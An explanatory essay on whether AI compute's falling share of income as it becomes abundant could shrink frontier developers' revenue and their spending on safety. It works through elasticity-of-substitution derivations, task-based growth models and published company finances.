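# Whether falling returns to abundant compute undercut AI developers' ability to fund safety

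## The claim and the terms it uses

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and pay for research and testing meant to stop those models from doing harm. How much they can spend on this work depends on what AI earns, which may not keep rising as AI spreads. An input can become so plentiful that its owners collect a smaller share of the economy's income than they did when it was scarce. A record wheat harvest, for example, can push the price down so far that the whole crop brings in less than a poor one would have. If AI work becomes extremely cheap while human work stays hard to replace, something similar could happen to the computing capacity behind AI. Some people infer that these companies would then have less to spend on safety.

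The inference is a chain of three links:

1. When computing capacity for AI becomes plentiful, and is hard to substitute for human work, its share of total income falls.
2. A falling share means lower revenue and profit for the companies that train the most capable models.
3. Lower profit means less funding for safety.

The claim links several quantities that are easy to conflate: the share of income that goes to computing capacity, the total income that goes to it, developers' profit, and the money and computing they devote to safety. In any given year, these could move in different directions.

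### Terms

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips. The same chips can serve customers, train the next model or run experiments. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, owns some chips and rents many more from cloud companies, which buy them from chip makers. The money customers pay for AI therefore passes through several companies.

An income share is the part of total income paid to one input. If a café has $1,000 a day to divide among everyone who contributes to it and pays $400 to its staff, labour's share is 40%.

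The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers swap one input for another. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which they use two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) gives an example in which wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment relative to labour, an elasticity of about two. If computing instead becomes 10% cheaper relative to wages and an office uses only 5% more of it per hour of staff time, the elasticity is about a half. Computing then makes up a smaller share of the office's costs, even though the office uses more of it.

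If the elasticity is above one, a fall in one input's price leads buyers to use so much more of it that it takes up a larger share of their spending. Economists call such inputs gross substitutes. If the elasticity is below one, the cheaper input takes up a smaller share, and the two are gross complements. Left and right shoes are the extreme case of complements, because people buy them in equal numbers even when one is cheaper.

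In economics, rent is income beyond all costs, including a normal return on capital. The only coffee stand inside a railway station can charge more than a stand on a street with five rivals. Whatever remains after wages, beans and a fair return on the owner's money is rent, and the owner keeps it until the station takes it by raising the lease payments. Much of the argument about AI profits is over which companies can keep their rent and which will lose it to the companies they depend on.

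Safety funding means the money and compute that developers or others spend on research, testing and safeguards meant to prevent harm from AI. It is like spending on car crash tests, which manufacturers or others can pay for. Compute counts because a safety team with salaries but no chips could not run many tests.

### How a debate about inequality led here

The modern argument over whether plentiful capital earns more or less began with Thomas Piketty, the French economist who published *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* in 2013. Capital here means everything productive except labour, from factories to barbers' chairs. Piketty predicted that its owners would take a rising share of income. Raval (2019), in *What's Wrong with Capital in the Twenty-First Century's Model?*, sets out the reasoning. In the long run, an economy's stock of capital, measured in years of output, equals its savings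 rate divided by its growth rate. If savings are 12% of output, a fall in growth from 3% to 1% raises the stock from four years' output to twelve. The extra capital lowers the return on each unit. Capital's share still rises if the return falls proportionally less than the stock grows, which requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one. Piketty inferred such a value because capital's share and the capital stock moved together during the twentieth century.

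Most of the objections from other economists were to that number. Summers (2014), in *The Inequality Puzzle*, asked whether 1% more capital, with everything else unchanged, would reduce the return to capital, relative to the return to labour, by more or less than 1%. Summers thought it would fall by more, and pointed to land. Land rents make up a larger share of income in Japan and the United Kingdom, where land is scarce, than in the United States and Canada, where it is plentiful. Rognlie (2014), in *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital*, reached the same view from the published estimates. Piketty replied to Summers, in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*, that he did not believe in the basic neoclassical model but found its language useful for replying to people who did.

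In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. In the past, they argue, capital needed workers to use it, and a third hammer adds little for a worker who has two. They also imagine a few people who own all the oases in a desert. One owner who digs another well gets richer. If all of them dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls so far that together they earn less than before, despite having much more to sell. They think full automation would end these falling returns, because robots and computers that need no human partner stay useful however many there are. The share of income going to their owners would then climb towards 100%.

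The worry about safety funding comes from the other branch of their argument, which they treat more briefly. If AI raises productivity enormously but people remain a bottleneck for some important goods and services, Trammell and Patel write, the share of budgets that goes to AI services "will eventually plateau or fall". Their subject is inequality, where the danger is that the owners of AI earn too much. Anyone who hopes that AI companies will pay for safety fears instead that those companies will earn too little. Trammell and Patel do not expect the bottleneck to last.

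### From plenty to a smaller share

The argument first requires that compute become plentiful relative to human work and that the elasticity of substitution between the two be below one. Automation could undo the second condition. A model that drafts contracts for a lawyer to check is a complement to the lawyer, but a model that needs no checking is a substitute. If enough work became automated in this second way, compute's share of income would rise as compute became more plentiful.

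Piketty and his critics were arguing about capital as a whole. Rognlie points out that most of the value of the existing capital stock lies in houses, apartments and offices, which cannot do a worker's job. Evidence that capital in general is a poor substitute for labour may therefore understate how well chips running programs that can write and reason would replace workers. It could instead overstate this, if AI turns out to need human judgement more than a warehouse does.

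Even if production were fully automated, people and machines might still be complements in what consumers like. In a follow-up essay, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell considers people who have every machine-made thing they could want and still enjoy a concert by human musicians. Once machine-made goods are plentiful enough, each doubling of their quantity cuts the value of one more unit by over half, so spending shifts towards the concert. Trammell thinks this will probably not hold up labour's share of income in the long run, and two of the reasons directly concern AI. First, a monopolist can keep the goods it sells scarce. Second, some goods, such as hacking and cybersecurity, are used in contests where what matters is having more than the other side, so spending on them need not shrink when everyone can afford more.

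Compute's share could also fall a little and then stop. Economic Forces argues similarly against Trammell and Patel that capital's share could rise from 30% to 70% and settle there, well short of 100%.

Compute's share of income can be measured before or after subtracting depreciation. Rognlie gives the example of a landlord who collects $1 from a building that meanwhile loses $0.40 of its value, leaving the landlord only $0.60 better off. The $1 is gross income and the $0.60 is net income. AI chips lose value much faster than buildings do, partly because better chips and models keep arriving, so compute's net share could fall while its gross share held steady.

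Growth models can show which assumptions produce a falling share. Statistical estimates of the elasticity and the record of labour's share in recent decades help test whether those assumptions have fit the economy so far.

### What developers keep

Compute's income can rise even as its share of the economy falls, if the economy grows enough. If compute earns 4% of a $100 trillion economy and later 3% of a $200 trillion one, its income rises from $4 trillion to $6 trillion. If its share fell to 1% instead, its income would halve to $2 trillion. The result depends on how far the share falls and how much the economy grows, and cheap compute would itself cause some of that growth. The oasis owners' total income fell along with their share. Whether compute's income would also fall is a separate question from whether its share declines.

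The income earned by compute is also distinct from the income of AI developers. A frontier developer sells the output of chips, but it also buys or rents the chips, often on a vast scale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the registration document that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Cheaper compute would seem to help a buyer of that size. If a developer charges 10 cents for a piece of work and pays 6 cents for the chip time, halving the price of chip time lets it keep 7 cents instead of 4, provided that no rival forces it to lower its own price. If a rival does, it may keep next to nothing. The outcome depends on economic rent and who can keep it, which the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour does not determine.

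History gives some reason for pessimism. Trammell and Patel note that most of the profit from a new technology has tended to go to the owners of whatever it makes more valuable, and that railways enriched the people who shipped goods more than the people who laid track. They add that developers still do better than the average firm. *Up the Stack* surveys railways, electricity, telecoms and airlines and is bleaker, finding that competition or regulation eventually left the firms that built the capacity with thin margins. But thin margins of this kind come from market structure, so developers could face or avoid them whether compute's share of the economy was rising or falling.

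Falling prices alone are a poor guide to what developers earn. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's effective price had dropped 38% since the start of August, and Anthropic's 22%. A 38% price cut lowers revenue only if the quantity sold rises by less than about 61% in response. Judging this step of the argument requires data on quantities as well as prices, company accounts that separate revenue from the cost of compute, and some idea of which firms in the supply chain can charge above cost.

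### From profit to safety funding

A user of the forum LessWrong, ceselder, asked whether safety research would be among the first things AI companies cut if venture capital became harder to get. The concern is plausible because safety research often brings in no identifiable revenue, and firms short of money tend to protect what sells.

The question was about investors' money, though, and investors can keep funding a company for years without profit. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic in March as selling below cost at investors' expense, much as venture capital once paid for cheap Uber rides. By October, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic was bringing in more cash than it spent and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. It could pay for safety work through a long period of poor profits if its leaders wanted to. OpenAI has less room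 to do so. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reported an operating loss of $13.5 billion in one quarter and investors who were hesitant to put in more. Investors put in money because they expect profit, so a lasting fall in what AI can earn would eventually reduce their funding too.

Cheaper compute also makes safety work cheaper. Suppose a safety team spends $50 million a year on compute and $50 million on salaries. If the price of compute halves, the team can do the same work for $75 million. But the argument assumes that human work stays scarce, which would raise wages. If the team's salaries rise by half, its total costs return to $100 million. How much more safety work a budget can fund when compute is cheap therefore depends on how much of the work people must do themselves, which is a question of the elasticity of substitution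 within the safety team. The amount of safety work needed may also grow, since cheap compute lets developers train stronger models.

Profit could affect safety without changing safety budgets. Smaller potential profits might make developers less eager to race one another, or thin margins might make each of them more afraid to slow down, and models of racing can show when either is likely. The direct evidence on safety budgets is what developers disclose about the staff, money and compute they assign to safety, especially in years when their finances changed sharply. Governments and philanthropists also fund some safety work, and their funding need not fall when a developer's profits do.

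## Why a plentiful input can earn less in total

Compute's total income is its price times the quantity in use. If the quantity grows tenfold and the price falls by more than 90%, the owners of compute collect less than before. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks distinguished an input's total income from its share of income. When an input becomes more plentiful, its total income rises if the price elasticity of demand for it is above one, meaning that a 1% fall in its price leads buyers to use over 1% more of it. Its share of income rises if its elasticity of substitution, a concept Hicks invented to state this rule, is above one. According to Flatau (2020), in *Hicks's The Theory Of Wages*, the concept became fundamental to later theories of growth.

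The worry about developers' income needs the first rule, while most of the evidence concerns the second. A short derivation connects them.

### Compute's share of income

A production function is a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. The usual choice for questions about substitution keeps the elasticity the same at every scale, and economists call it the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. With K for the quantity of compute, L for human work and Y for output, it is

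Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity of substitution is σ, and the weight a, between zero and one, reflects how much production relies on compute. The model leaves out buildings, land and other inputs.

Under competitive pricing, a unit of compute costs what one more unit would add to output. If it cost less, buyers would bid for more of it until the price rose. Calculus gives this price, r, as

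r = a(Y/K)^(1/σ).

Multiplying by K gives compute's total income, and dividing that by Y gives its share, s:

s = rK/Y = aK^ρ / [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ].

More compute raises compute's share when σ is above one (ρ is positive), lowers it when σ is below one (ρ is negative), and leaves it at a when σ is exactly one. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) put today's elasticity between labour and capital as a whole at no more than one, and they treat AI pushing it above one as the event that would transform growth.

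The price of compute falls as K grows, whatever the value of σ. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), which models AI as a separate kind of capital, shows that the rental price of AI falls at every elasticity tested, while AI's share rises only at elasticities above one. Falling AI prices are therefore not evidence that σ is low.

### When total income rises

Suppose compute grows by 1% and human work does not change. Because compute is paid what it adds, output grows by s percent, or 0.05% if compute earns 5% of income. Output per unit of compute, Y/K, therefore falls by (1 − s) percent. By the price formula above, the price of compute then falls by (1 − s)/σ percent.

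A 1% rise in quantity thus goes with a price fall of (1 − s)/σ percent, which makes the price elasticity of demand for compute

σ/(1 − s).

Total income rises if the price falls by less than 1% when the quantity grows by 1%. That requires (1 − s)/σ to be below one, or

s > 1 − σ.

If σ is one or more, any positive share meets this condition. If σ is 0.5, more compute brings its owners more money only if compute already earns over half of all income. If σ is 0.8, it must already earn over a fifth.

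Under this condition, compute's income can rise while its share falls, but only within a narrow range of σ when the share is small. At a share of 5%, σ would have to lie between 0.95 and 1. In the earlier example, where compute's share fell from 4% to 3% while the economy doubled, most of the growth would have to come from sources other than compute. For more compute alone to produce that result, σ would have to be about 0.985 and the quantity of compute would have to grow roughly 450-million-fold.

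When compute starts with a larger share of income, its total income has more room to grow before it falls. Suppose σ is 0.5 and compute earns 60% of income. As the quantity of compute grows by half, its total income rises by about 4% and peaks, with its share down to 50%, which is 1 − σ. Total income then falls, returning to its starting level when the quantity reaches 2.25 times the original and dropping below it after that. If AI took over much of the economy's work and σ were still below one, the owners of compute could prosper for a time and then see their income shrink as they kept building.

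### A tenfold increase in compute

Suppose compute starts out earning 5% of income, and its quantity grows tenfold while human work stays the same. We measure K, L and Y in units that make each equal to one at the start, so a is 0.05.

With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and output becomes

Y = 1/(0.05/10 + 0.95) = 1/0.955 = 1.047.

Compute's share is 0.005/0.955, or 0.52%. Its income is 0.0052 × 1.047 = 0.0055, compared with 0.05 at the start, a fall of 89%.

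The general formula would require dividing by zero at σ = 1, but its limit as σ approaches one is the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^a × L^(1 − a). Output is then 10^0.05 = 1.122. Compute still earns 5% of output, so its income also rises by 12%.

With σ = 2, ρ is one half and

Y = (0.05 × √10 + 0.95)² = 1.108² = 1.228.

Compute's share is 0.158/1.108, or 14.3%, and its income is 0.143 × 1.228 = 0.175, which is 3.5 times what it was.

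| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | +4.7% | +12.2% | +22.8% |
| Price of a unit of compute | −98.9% | −88.8% | −65.0% |
| Compute's share of income | 0.5% | 5% | 14.3% |
| Compute's total income | −89% | +12% | 3.5 times |
| Total income of human work | +9.6% | +12.2% | +10.8% |

In a $100 trillion economy with σ = 0.5, output would rise by $4.7 trillion, while compute's income would fall from $5 trillion to about $0.55 trillion. People would receive the whole gain in output plus the income that compute lost. Further growth in compute would add very little, because even an unlimited quantity could raise output by only 5.3% in total. Trammell explains in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that output approaches an upper bound when human work is fixed and the elasticity is below one, much as extra factories produce very little when there is hardly anyone to operate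 them.

Human income rises in every column. This follows from another of Hicks's rules, that when one input becomes more plentiful, the others together always earn more. A particular input can still earn less. In *The Theory of Wages*, confectioners lose income when there are too many bakers, because bakers can easily enter their trade. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, which includes ordinary physical capital as a third input, more AI lowers wages once the elasticity between AI and labour exceeds about three.

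At σ = 0.5, the safety team in the earlier example, which spends equally on compute and salaries, could do the same work for around 45% less. But if its budget fell by 89%, as compute's income does, it could afford only about a fifth as much work as before.

The price elasticity changes as compute's share changes. *The Theory of Wages* contains a more general formula for the elasticity, and *The elasticity of derived demand, factor substitution, and product demand* points out that Hicks's derivation wrongly treated the share as constant. In this example, applying the starting elasticity of 0.53 to the whole tenfold increase would cause only a small error, giving a fall in income of 87% instead of 89%.

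Economic Forces describes accumulation under a low elasticity as self-correcting, because investors stop adding capital once its return no longer covers depreciation and the reward they want for waiting. For the most advanced AI hardware, it estimates depreciation at perhaps 30% of the purchase price a year and the reward for waiting at perhaps 3%. A 98.9% fall in price could therefore last only if the cost of producing chips, or the computation they deliver, fell by a similar factor. Otherwise, investors would stop expanding much earlier.

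A modest difference in σ makes a very large difference to compute's total income when its cost falls. Suppose the cost of a unit of compute falls by 90% and competition passes the whole saving on to buyers. With σ = 0.5, they use about 3.3 times as much compute and spend 67% less on it. With σ = 2, they use 361 times as much and spend 36 times as much, which raises compute's share of income to 50%.

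### What the calculation holds fixed

The calculation keeps the weight a at 0.05, which assumes that AI can do the same tasks after the expansion as before it. Growth models in which AI keeps taking over new tasks drop this assumption. The calculation also bases the value of compute on what compute earns now. With a share of 5% and σ = 0.5, the formula implies that no quantity of compute could ever add much to output. That conclusion is doubtful, since compute's share may be small only because businesses have not yet worked out how to use it.

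Better models can raise or lower compute's income, depending on what the improvement does. Trammell writes output as a function of AK and BL, where A is how much work each unit of capital does and B is how productive each unit of human work is. When the capital is compute, software that lets every chip do ten times as much of the same work has the same effect on output as ten times as many chips. With σ = 0.5, either change would cut compute's total income by 89%. A model that can do work no earlier model could do can raise compute's income, because it increases the weight on compute. A model that makes people more productive can also raise it, because it increases the effective quantity of human work, which compute needs.

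In the tenfold example with σ = 0.5, effective human work would have to roughly triple to keep compute's income at its original level. The number of workers will not triple in a few years, though AI might conceivably make existing workers three times as productive.

The fall in total income also depends on competitive pricing. A single owner of all compute would restrict supply rather than sell ten times as much at a hundredth of the price, which would bring in only a tenth of the income. Companies with some market power would also restrict supply, but by less.

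Finally, σ can change over time. Hicks described three ways a cheaper input replaces a more expensive one: consumers buy more of the products that use a lot of the cheaper input, firms adopt known methods that were unprofitable before, and the new prices encourage the invention of methods that use more of it. Such inventions raise the elasticity of substitution. Cheap compute could likewise lead firms to take processes designed for people and rebuild them around AI. That takes years, so an elasticity measured soon after a price cut would miss most of the effect.

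### An elasticity that rises with better AI

Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, built a model in which the elasticity, σ, rises as AI improves. They started from a claim popular among AI executives. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, greeted cheaper AI with "Jevons paradox strikes again!", referring to the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase the total amount people use. Narayanan and Pace argue that the executives seem to want a larger share of the money spent in a market. Price cuts bring that only if σ is above one, so talk of the paradox amounts to a politer way of predicting that AI will replace human work.

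In their model, customers divide their spending between AI-made and human-made versions of a good. The human version costs 1 and the AI version costs p, which is less than 1. AI's share of revenue, R, is

R = αp^(1 − σ) / [(1 − α) + αp^(1 − σ)],

where α is the weight customers put on the AI version. A 1% price cut changes this share by (σ − 1)(1 − R) percent. If AI has 5% of the revenue and σ is 0.5, its revenue share falls by about 0.48% of itself. If σ is 2, it rises by 0.95%.

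With σ below one, a price cut always reduces AI's revenue in this model when total spending stays the same, even if AI's share is large. The condition s > 1 − σ disappears because Narayanan and Pace fix the price of human work, whereas the derivation above fixes its quantity. Hicks's general formula for the price elasticity of demand covers both cases:

[σ(η + e) + se(η − σ)] / [η + e − s(η − σ)].

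Here η is the price elasticity of demand for the finished product and e is the elasticity of supply of the other input, human work. If the quantity of human work is fixed (e = 0) and buyers will take any amount of output at a constant price (η infinite), the formula reduces to σ/(1 − s). If any amount of human work is available at a constant wage (e infinite), it reduces to (1 − s)σ + sη, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2017) call the fundamental law of factor demand. When η is one, total spending on the product is constant, which gives the result of Narayanan and Pace.

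Holding the quantity of human work fixed, rather than its price, makes little difference to the price elasticity while AI is a small part of the economy. With σ = 0.5 and an AI share of 5%, the elasticity is 0.526 with quantity fixed and 0.525 with price fixed. At a share of 50%, the elasticities are 1 and 0.75.

Narayanan and Pace then let σ start at zero and rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute. If compute grows at a steady rate, σ rises by the same amount every year. Until σ reaches one, faster price cuts mean lower AI revenue. The table gives some of their scenarios, all of which start with an AI price half the human price and a weight α of 0.1%.

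| Yearly rise in σ | Yearly fall in AI price | Years until σ = 1 | AI's revenue share after 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 39% | 40 | 0.001% | 0.002% |
| 0.075 | 39% | 13 | 0.024% | nearly 100% |
| 0.075 | 78% | 13 | 0.002% | nearly 100% |
| 0.225 | 39% | 4 | 55% | nearly 100% |
| 0.225 | 78% | 4 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The dates deserve little weight. Narayanan and Pace tentatively suggest values that would make σ rise by about 0.05 a year and cross one after twenty years. They base that rate partly on how quickly a language model's errors in predicting text shrink as compute grows, but there is no particular reason to expect workers to become easier to replace at the same rate. They also chose a straight-line path for σ for simplicity.

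Holding α constant while σ rises is also a problem. Trammell objects to a similar step by Korinek and Suh, who calculated future wages by raising the elasticity of a CES function while keeping its weights the same. Trammell argues that nothing justifies keeping those particular weights, and that different ones could give an arbitrarily different answer. The same objection applies to the paths in the table, but not to the formula for a price cut at a given σ.

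Higher education is the most useful real case that Narayanan and Pace offer. Cheap accredited universities that award credit by examination have existed for decades, and the internet then cut the cost of distributing lectures to almost nothing. Yet Thomas Edison State University, one of the cheap American ones, has fewer than 12,000 students. Narayanan and Pace take this as a market with σ below one, where students want to be with others their age and make contacts. The cheap universities earned little revenue despite their low prices because they offered a poor substitute for what students wanted. AI tutoring might face the same obstacle, or be good enough to overcome it.

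### What fast-growing AI income implies

While compute's share is small, the price elasticity σ/(1 − s) is almost equal to σ, which gives a rough way to interpret growth in AI income. If only the quantity of compute changes, doubling it roughly halves compute's income when σ is 0.5, leaves it about the same when σ is 1, and raises it by around 40% when σ is 2. Income would double along with compute only if the price stayed the same, which would require compute to be a perfect substitute for human work.

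So if σ is well below one, cheaper compute alone cannot make AI income grow quickly. Something else must be increasing demand, such as models that can do new kinds of work, tools that make people more productive, or customers who have only now found a use for existing AI. Even an elasticity of one would not be enough, since it raised income by only 12% in the tenfold example.

If firms take years to respond to a price cut, spending on compute may drop at first and then recover, which would look like growth. But with a long-run σ of 0.5, spending would stay below its original level, so the delay could not explain income that keeps reaching new highs.

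Rapid growth in AI income is therefore equally consistent with a σ above one and with a low σ combined with demand that is rising faster than added compute is lowering the price. The difference matters for safety funding. If σ is above one, more compute raises compute's income even after the models stop improving. If σ is 0.5, demand has to keep rising as compute grows just to hold that income steady. In the tenfold example, the weight on compute would have to rise from 5% to about 28% for its owners to earn as much as before. If new uses then appeared more slowly while chip production kept expanding, their income would fall, perhaps soon after years of record revenue.

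## Growth models in which AI takes over human tasks

The two-input formula kept the weight on compute fixed, but task-based models let it rise as AI takes over work that people used to do. A restaurant, for example, has to take bookings, cook food and wash dishes. The owner uses a person or a machine for each task, whichever costs less, and automation means switching a task from people to machines. People and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, since a plate is equally clean either way, but they are complements when they do different tasks, because clean plates are of little use without food.

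### Cheaper machines against wider automation

Machines' share of income falls when machines get cheaper, because buyers then spend a smaller part of their money on the tasks machines already do. The share rises when machines take over another task, since spending on that task becomes income for machines.

Suppose that all tasks matter equally and that a machine does any automated task at a fraction p of the human cost. If machines do a fraction β of the tasks, and the elasticity of substitution among tasks is σ, their share of income is

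βp^(1 − σ) / [βp^(1 − σ) + (1 − β)].

The table shows this share when σ is 0.3.

| Tasks automated | Machine cost 1/2 of human cost | 1/20 | 1/100 | 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 3% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 48% | 16% | 6% | 1% |
| 95% | 92% | 70% | 43% | 13% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If machines do 20% of tasks and their cost falls from a half to a twentieth of the human cost, their share of spending drops from 13% to 3%. To keep that share at 13%, they would have to do about 56% of tasks. Once machines do everything, their share no longer depends on their cost, because buyers have no human work left to spend on.

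### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fit a model of this kind to about seventy years of American data. They set the elasticity of substitution among tasks at 0.3. This value has to be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour because firms respond to cheaper machines partly by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

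When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, tasks are what Jones and Tonetti call weak links, meaning that the scarcest one limits output however plentiful the others become. They consider what would happen if AI did half of all paid work, about a third of the economy, with infinite productivity. Output would rise by less than a fifth. Under competition, the price of that work would fall to zero, and so would its share of income, which starts at a third. This is the most extreme case of the worry that returns fall as compute becomes abundant.

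To measure the two forces in the past, Jones and Tonetti estimated what fraction of tasks machines did in each decade. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate when machines took them over. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Capital's share of income rose much less, from 35% to 42%. Jones and Tonetti calculate that capital's share would now be close to zero if machines had kept improving after 1950 without taking on any new tasks.

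That calculation depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of how fast firms automated tasks in the past. Under those estimates, machines' productivity at a given task must have grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If firms automated half as fast, the minimum falls to 0.1 points, and the data no longer show that two strong forces were offsetting each other.

By these estimates, firms automated about 1.7% of the tasks people still did each year in private business as a whole, and 4.2% in computer and electronics manufacturing, the fastest of the sectors studied. If the cost of machine work falls by 30% a year, machines start out doing 20% of tasks, and σ is 0.3, firms would have to automate 5.4% of the remaining human tasks in the first year, faster than either estimated rate, just to keep machines' share of income steady.

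Computers are probably the closest precedent for AI chips. Their share of income in private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though firms now use far more computing power. Jones and Tonetti take this as a sign of an elasticity below one. Earlier slides by Jones for the Hoover Institution (2025) describe the limiting case, in which computers keep getting cheaper and their share of income falls to zero.

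But computers' total income rose even as their share fell from 4.3% to 3.0%. Economic growth of about 43% was enough to offset that drop, and American output has grown by more than that since 2000, even after inflation. The figures also come from a December 2024 statistical release, which was too early to include most of the spending on AI chips. While computers' share was falling, the share of capital as a whole rose from 33% to 42%, so a model that predicts a rising share for capital does not necessarily predict a rising share for compute.

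### Three futures for capital's share

In their projections, Jones and Tonetti also let machines take over research. New ideas improve the machines, which then take over more tasks, including more research. In the slower of two versions, machines improve at each task 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as in private business since 1950. In the faster version, the gap is 9.5 points, as in the computer industry. The long-run result depends on what happens to the tasks that are hardest to automate.

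| Hardest tasks | Capital's share in the long run | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| Machines eventually do all of them | 100% | Explodes |
| The human fraction shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Near today's level | Speeds up, and explodes in the faster version |
| People do 3% of tasks forever | 0% | Slows to about 0.5% a year |

In the middle case, capital's share settles at 1/[μ(1 − σ)], where μ measures how quickly machines lose their advantage as tasks get harder to automate. The preliminary March 2026 draft gives a share of about 36%, but its listed values, μ = 3.46 and σ = 0.3, produce 41%. A σ of 0.2 would produce 36%. If machines lost their advantage so gradually that μ(1 − σ) was one or less, capital's share would go to 100% in this case too, even though people would always have something left to do.

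In the slower version, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and the three cases look alike for about 75 years. Growth figures from the next few decades would therefore not show which case the economy was heading for.

The numbers are still changing. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a set of slides from May, puts growth in the faster version at 13% a year by 2040, up from just under 10% in the March draft. A later version of the paper uses an elasticity of 0.2, according to a July blog post, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). That would make the weak links limit growth more.

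In a paper with the same title as the slides, Jones points out that weak links may bring forward the dangers of AI even while delaying its benefits. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering but little else could still help someone hack the financial system. Developers might then need costly safeguards well before they earn much from AI.

### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, finds in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) that compute's share of income eventually approaches 100%. His model assumes that AI can eventually do any kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that total compute grows without limit. He applies the first assumption even to therapy, arguing that enough compute would make up for the missing human touch.

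Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or moving goods, must expand for the economy to keep growing, and if it doesn't, its price rises without limit. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, which might include crafts and hospitality. As compute accumulates, AI comes to do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, because otherwise the work left to people would hold back everything else. People may keep some supplementary work, but their wages for it cannot exceed what it would cost to have AI do the work.

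If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is the quantity of compute, H is the compute it would take to replicate all human workers, and A is a constant. Extra compute can do more of every task at once, so its price stops falling when it reaches A. Compute's share of income is Q/(Q + H), which approaches 100% as Q grows. Supplementary work adds only a limited amount to human income, so it does not change this result.

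The rise could take a while. Restrepo puts the computing capacity of the world economy at about 10^21 operations a second and that of a human brain at between 10^16 and 10^18. For eight billion people, that makes H roughly 10^26 to 10^28. Even if AI could already do all essential work, compute would earn far less than 1% of income on this formula. If capacity doubled every year, it would match H in 16 to 23 years. Brain estimates are a very rough guide to how much compute it would take to replace a worker, though, and better algorithms could shorten the wait considerably.

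Compute can also lose value as AI takes over tasks. If AI can do more tasks than there are chips to run it on, each added unit of compute is worth slightly less than the last, until the price settles at A. If chips are plentiful but AI can do few tasks, the price can jump whenever AI learns a new one. The price of compute can therefore fall for a long time even if compute eventually earns nearly all income.

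### The assumption that separates the two models

Restrepo's result holds at any elasticity among tasks. Jones and Tonetti get much the same result with an elasticity of 0.3 when they assume machines eventually do everything. The models differ in whether the cost of replacing people in essential work has an upper limit. Restrepo assumes it does, so even the work hardest to automate takes only a finite amount of compute. In Jones and Tonetti's middle case, the cost of machine work relative to human work rises without limit as tasks get harder. In their incomplete case, machines cannot do the last 3% of tasks at any price.

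Their examples of work that people may keep for decades include running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outdo people by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs growth requires, and argues that the elasticity will then stop mattering for growth because the remaining weak links will no longer be human. This forecast depends on robots with general skills arriving around the end of this decade, much earlier than Jones and Tonetti's slower version implies.

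The post expects the later weak links to be things like energy. In that case, chip owners might not do well, because much of the income could go to owners of power plants. Restrepo's result obscures this possibility because he treats compute, where necessary, as a bundle of computing and energy. The bundle could earn nearly all income even if chips earned only a modest part of it.

A low elasticity of substitution between tasks may even help automation. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model machines that learn each task from the data generated whenever anyone does it. If tasks are complements, the ones machines do badly must still be done, so data on them keeps accumulating and machines eventually take over almost all tasks. Output continues to grow while wages stall, so capital's share of income approaches 100%. If tasks are easy enough to substitute, producers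 may concentrate on what machines already do well, and automation can remain incomplete.

Complementarity shrinks machines' share when the set of automated tasks is fixed, but over a longer period it can enlarge that set. This expansion is slow. Without further investment in machines, the fraction of tasks left to people falls as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last.

### Work that people want from people

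Trammell's essay for Forethought, the source of the earlier concert example, starts from machines that can do everything a human body and mind can do. It uses a utility function, a formula for how well off someone is, to show how labour could still earn most of the income:

u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

K is the quantity of machine-made goods, L is the quantity of human work that people want for its own sake, and e is about 2.718. Machine-made goods can raise a person's wellbeing by at most 10 and human work by at most 1, so people could live well without any human work.

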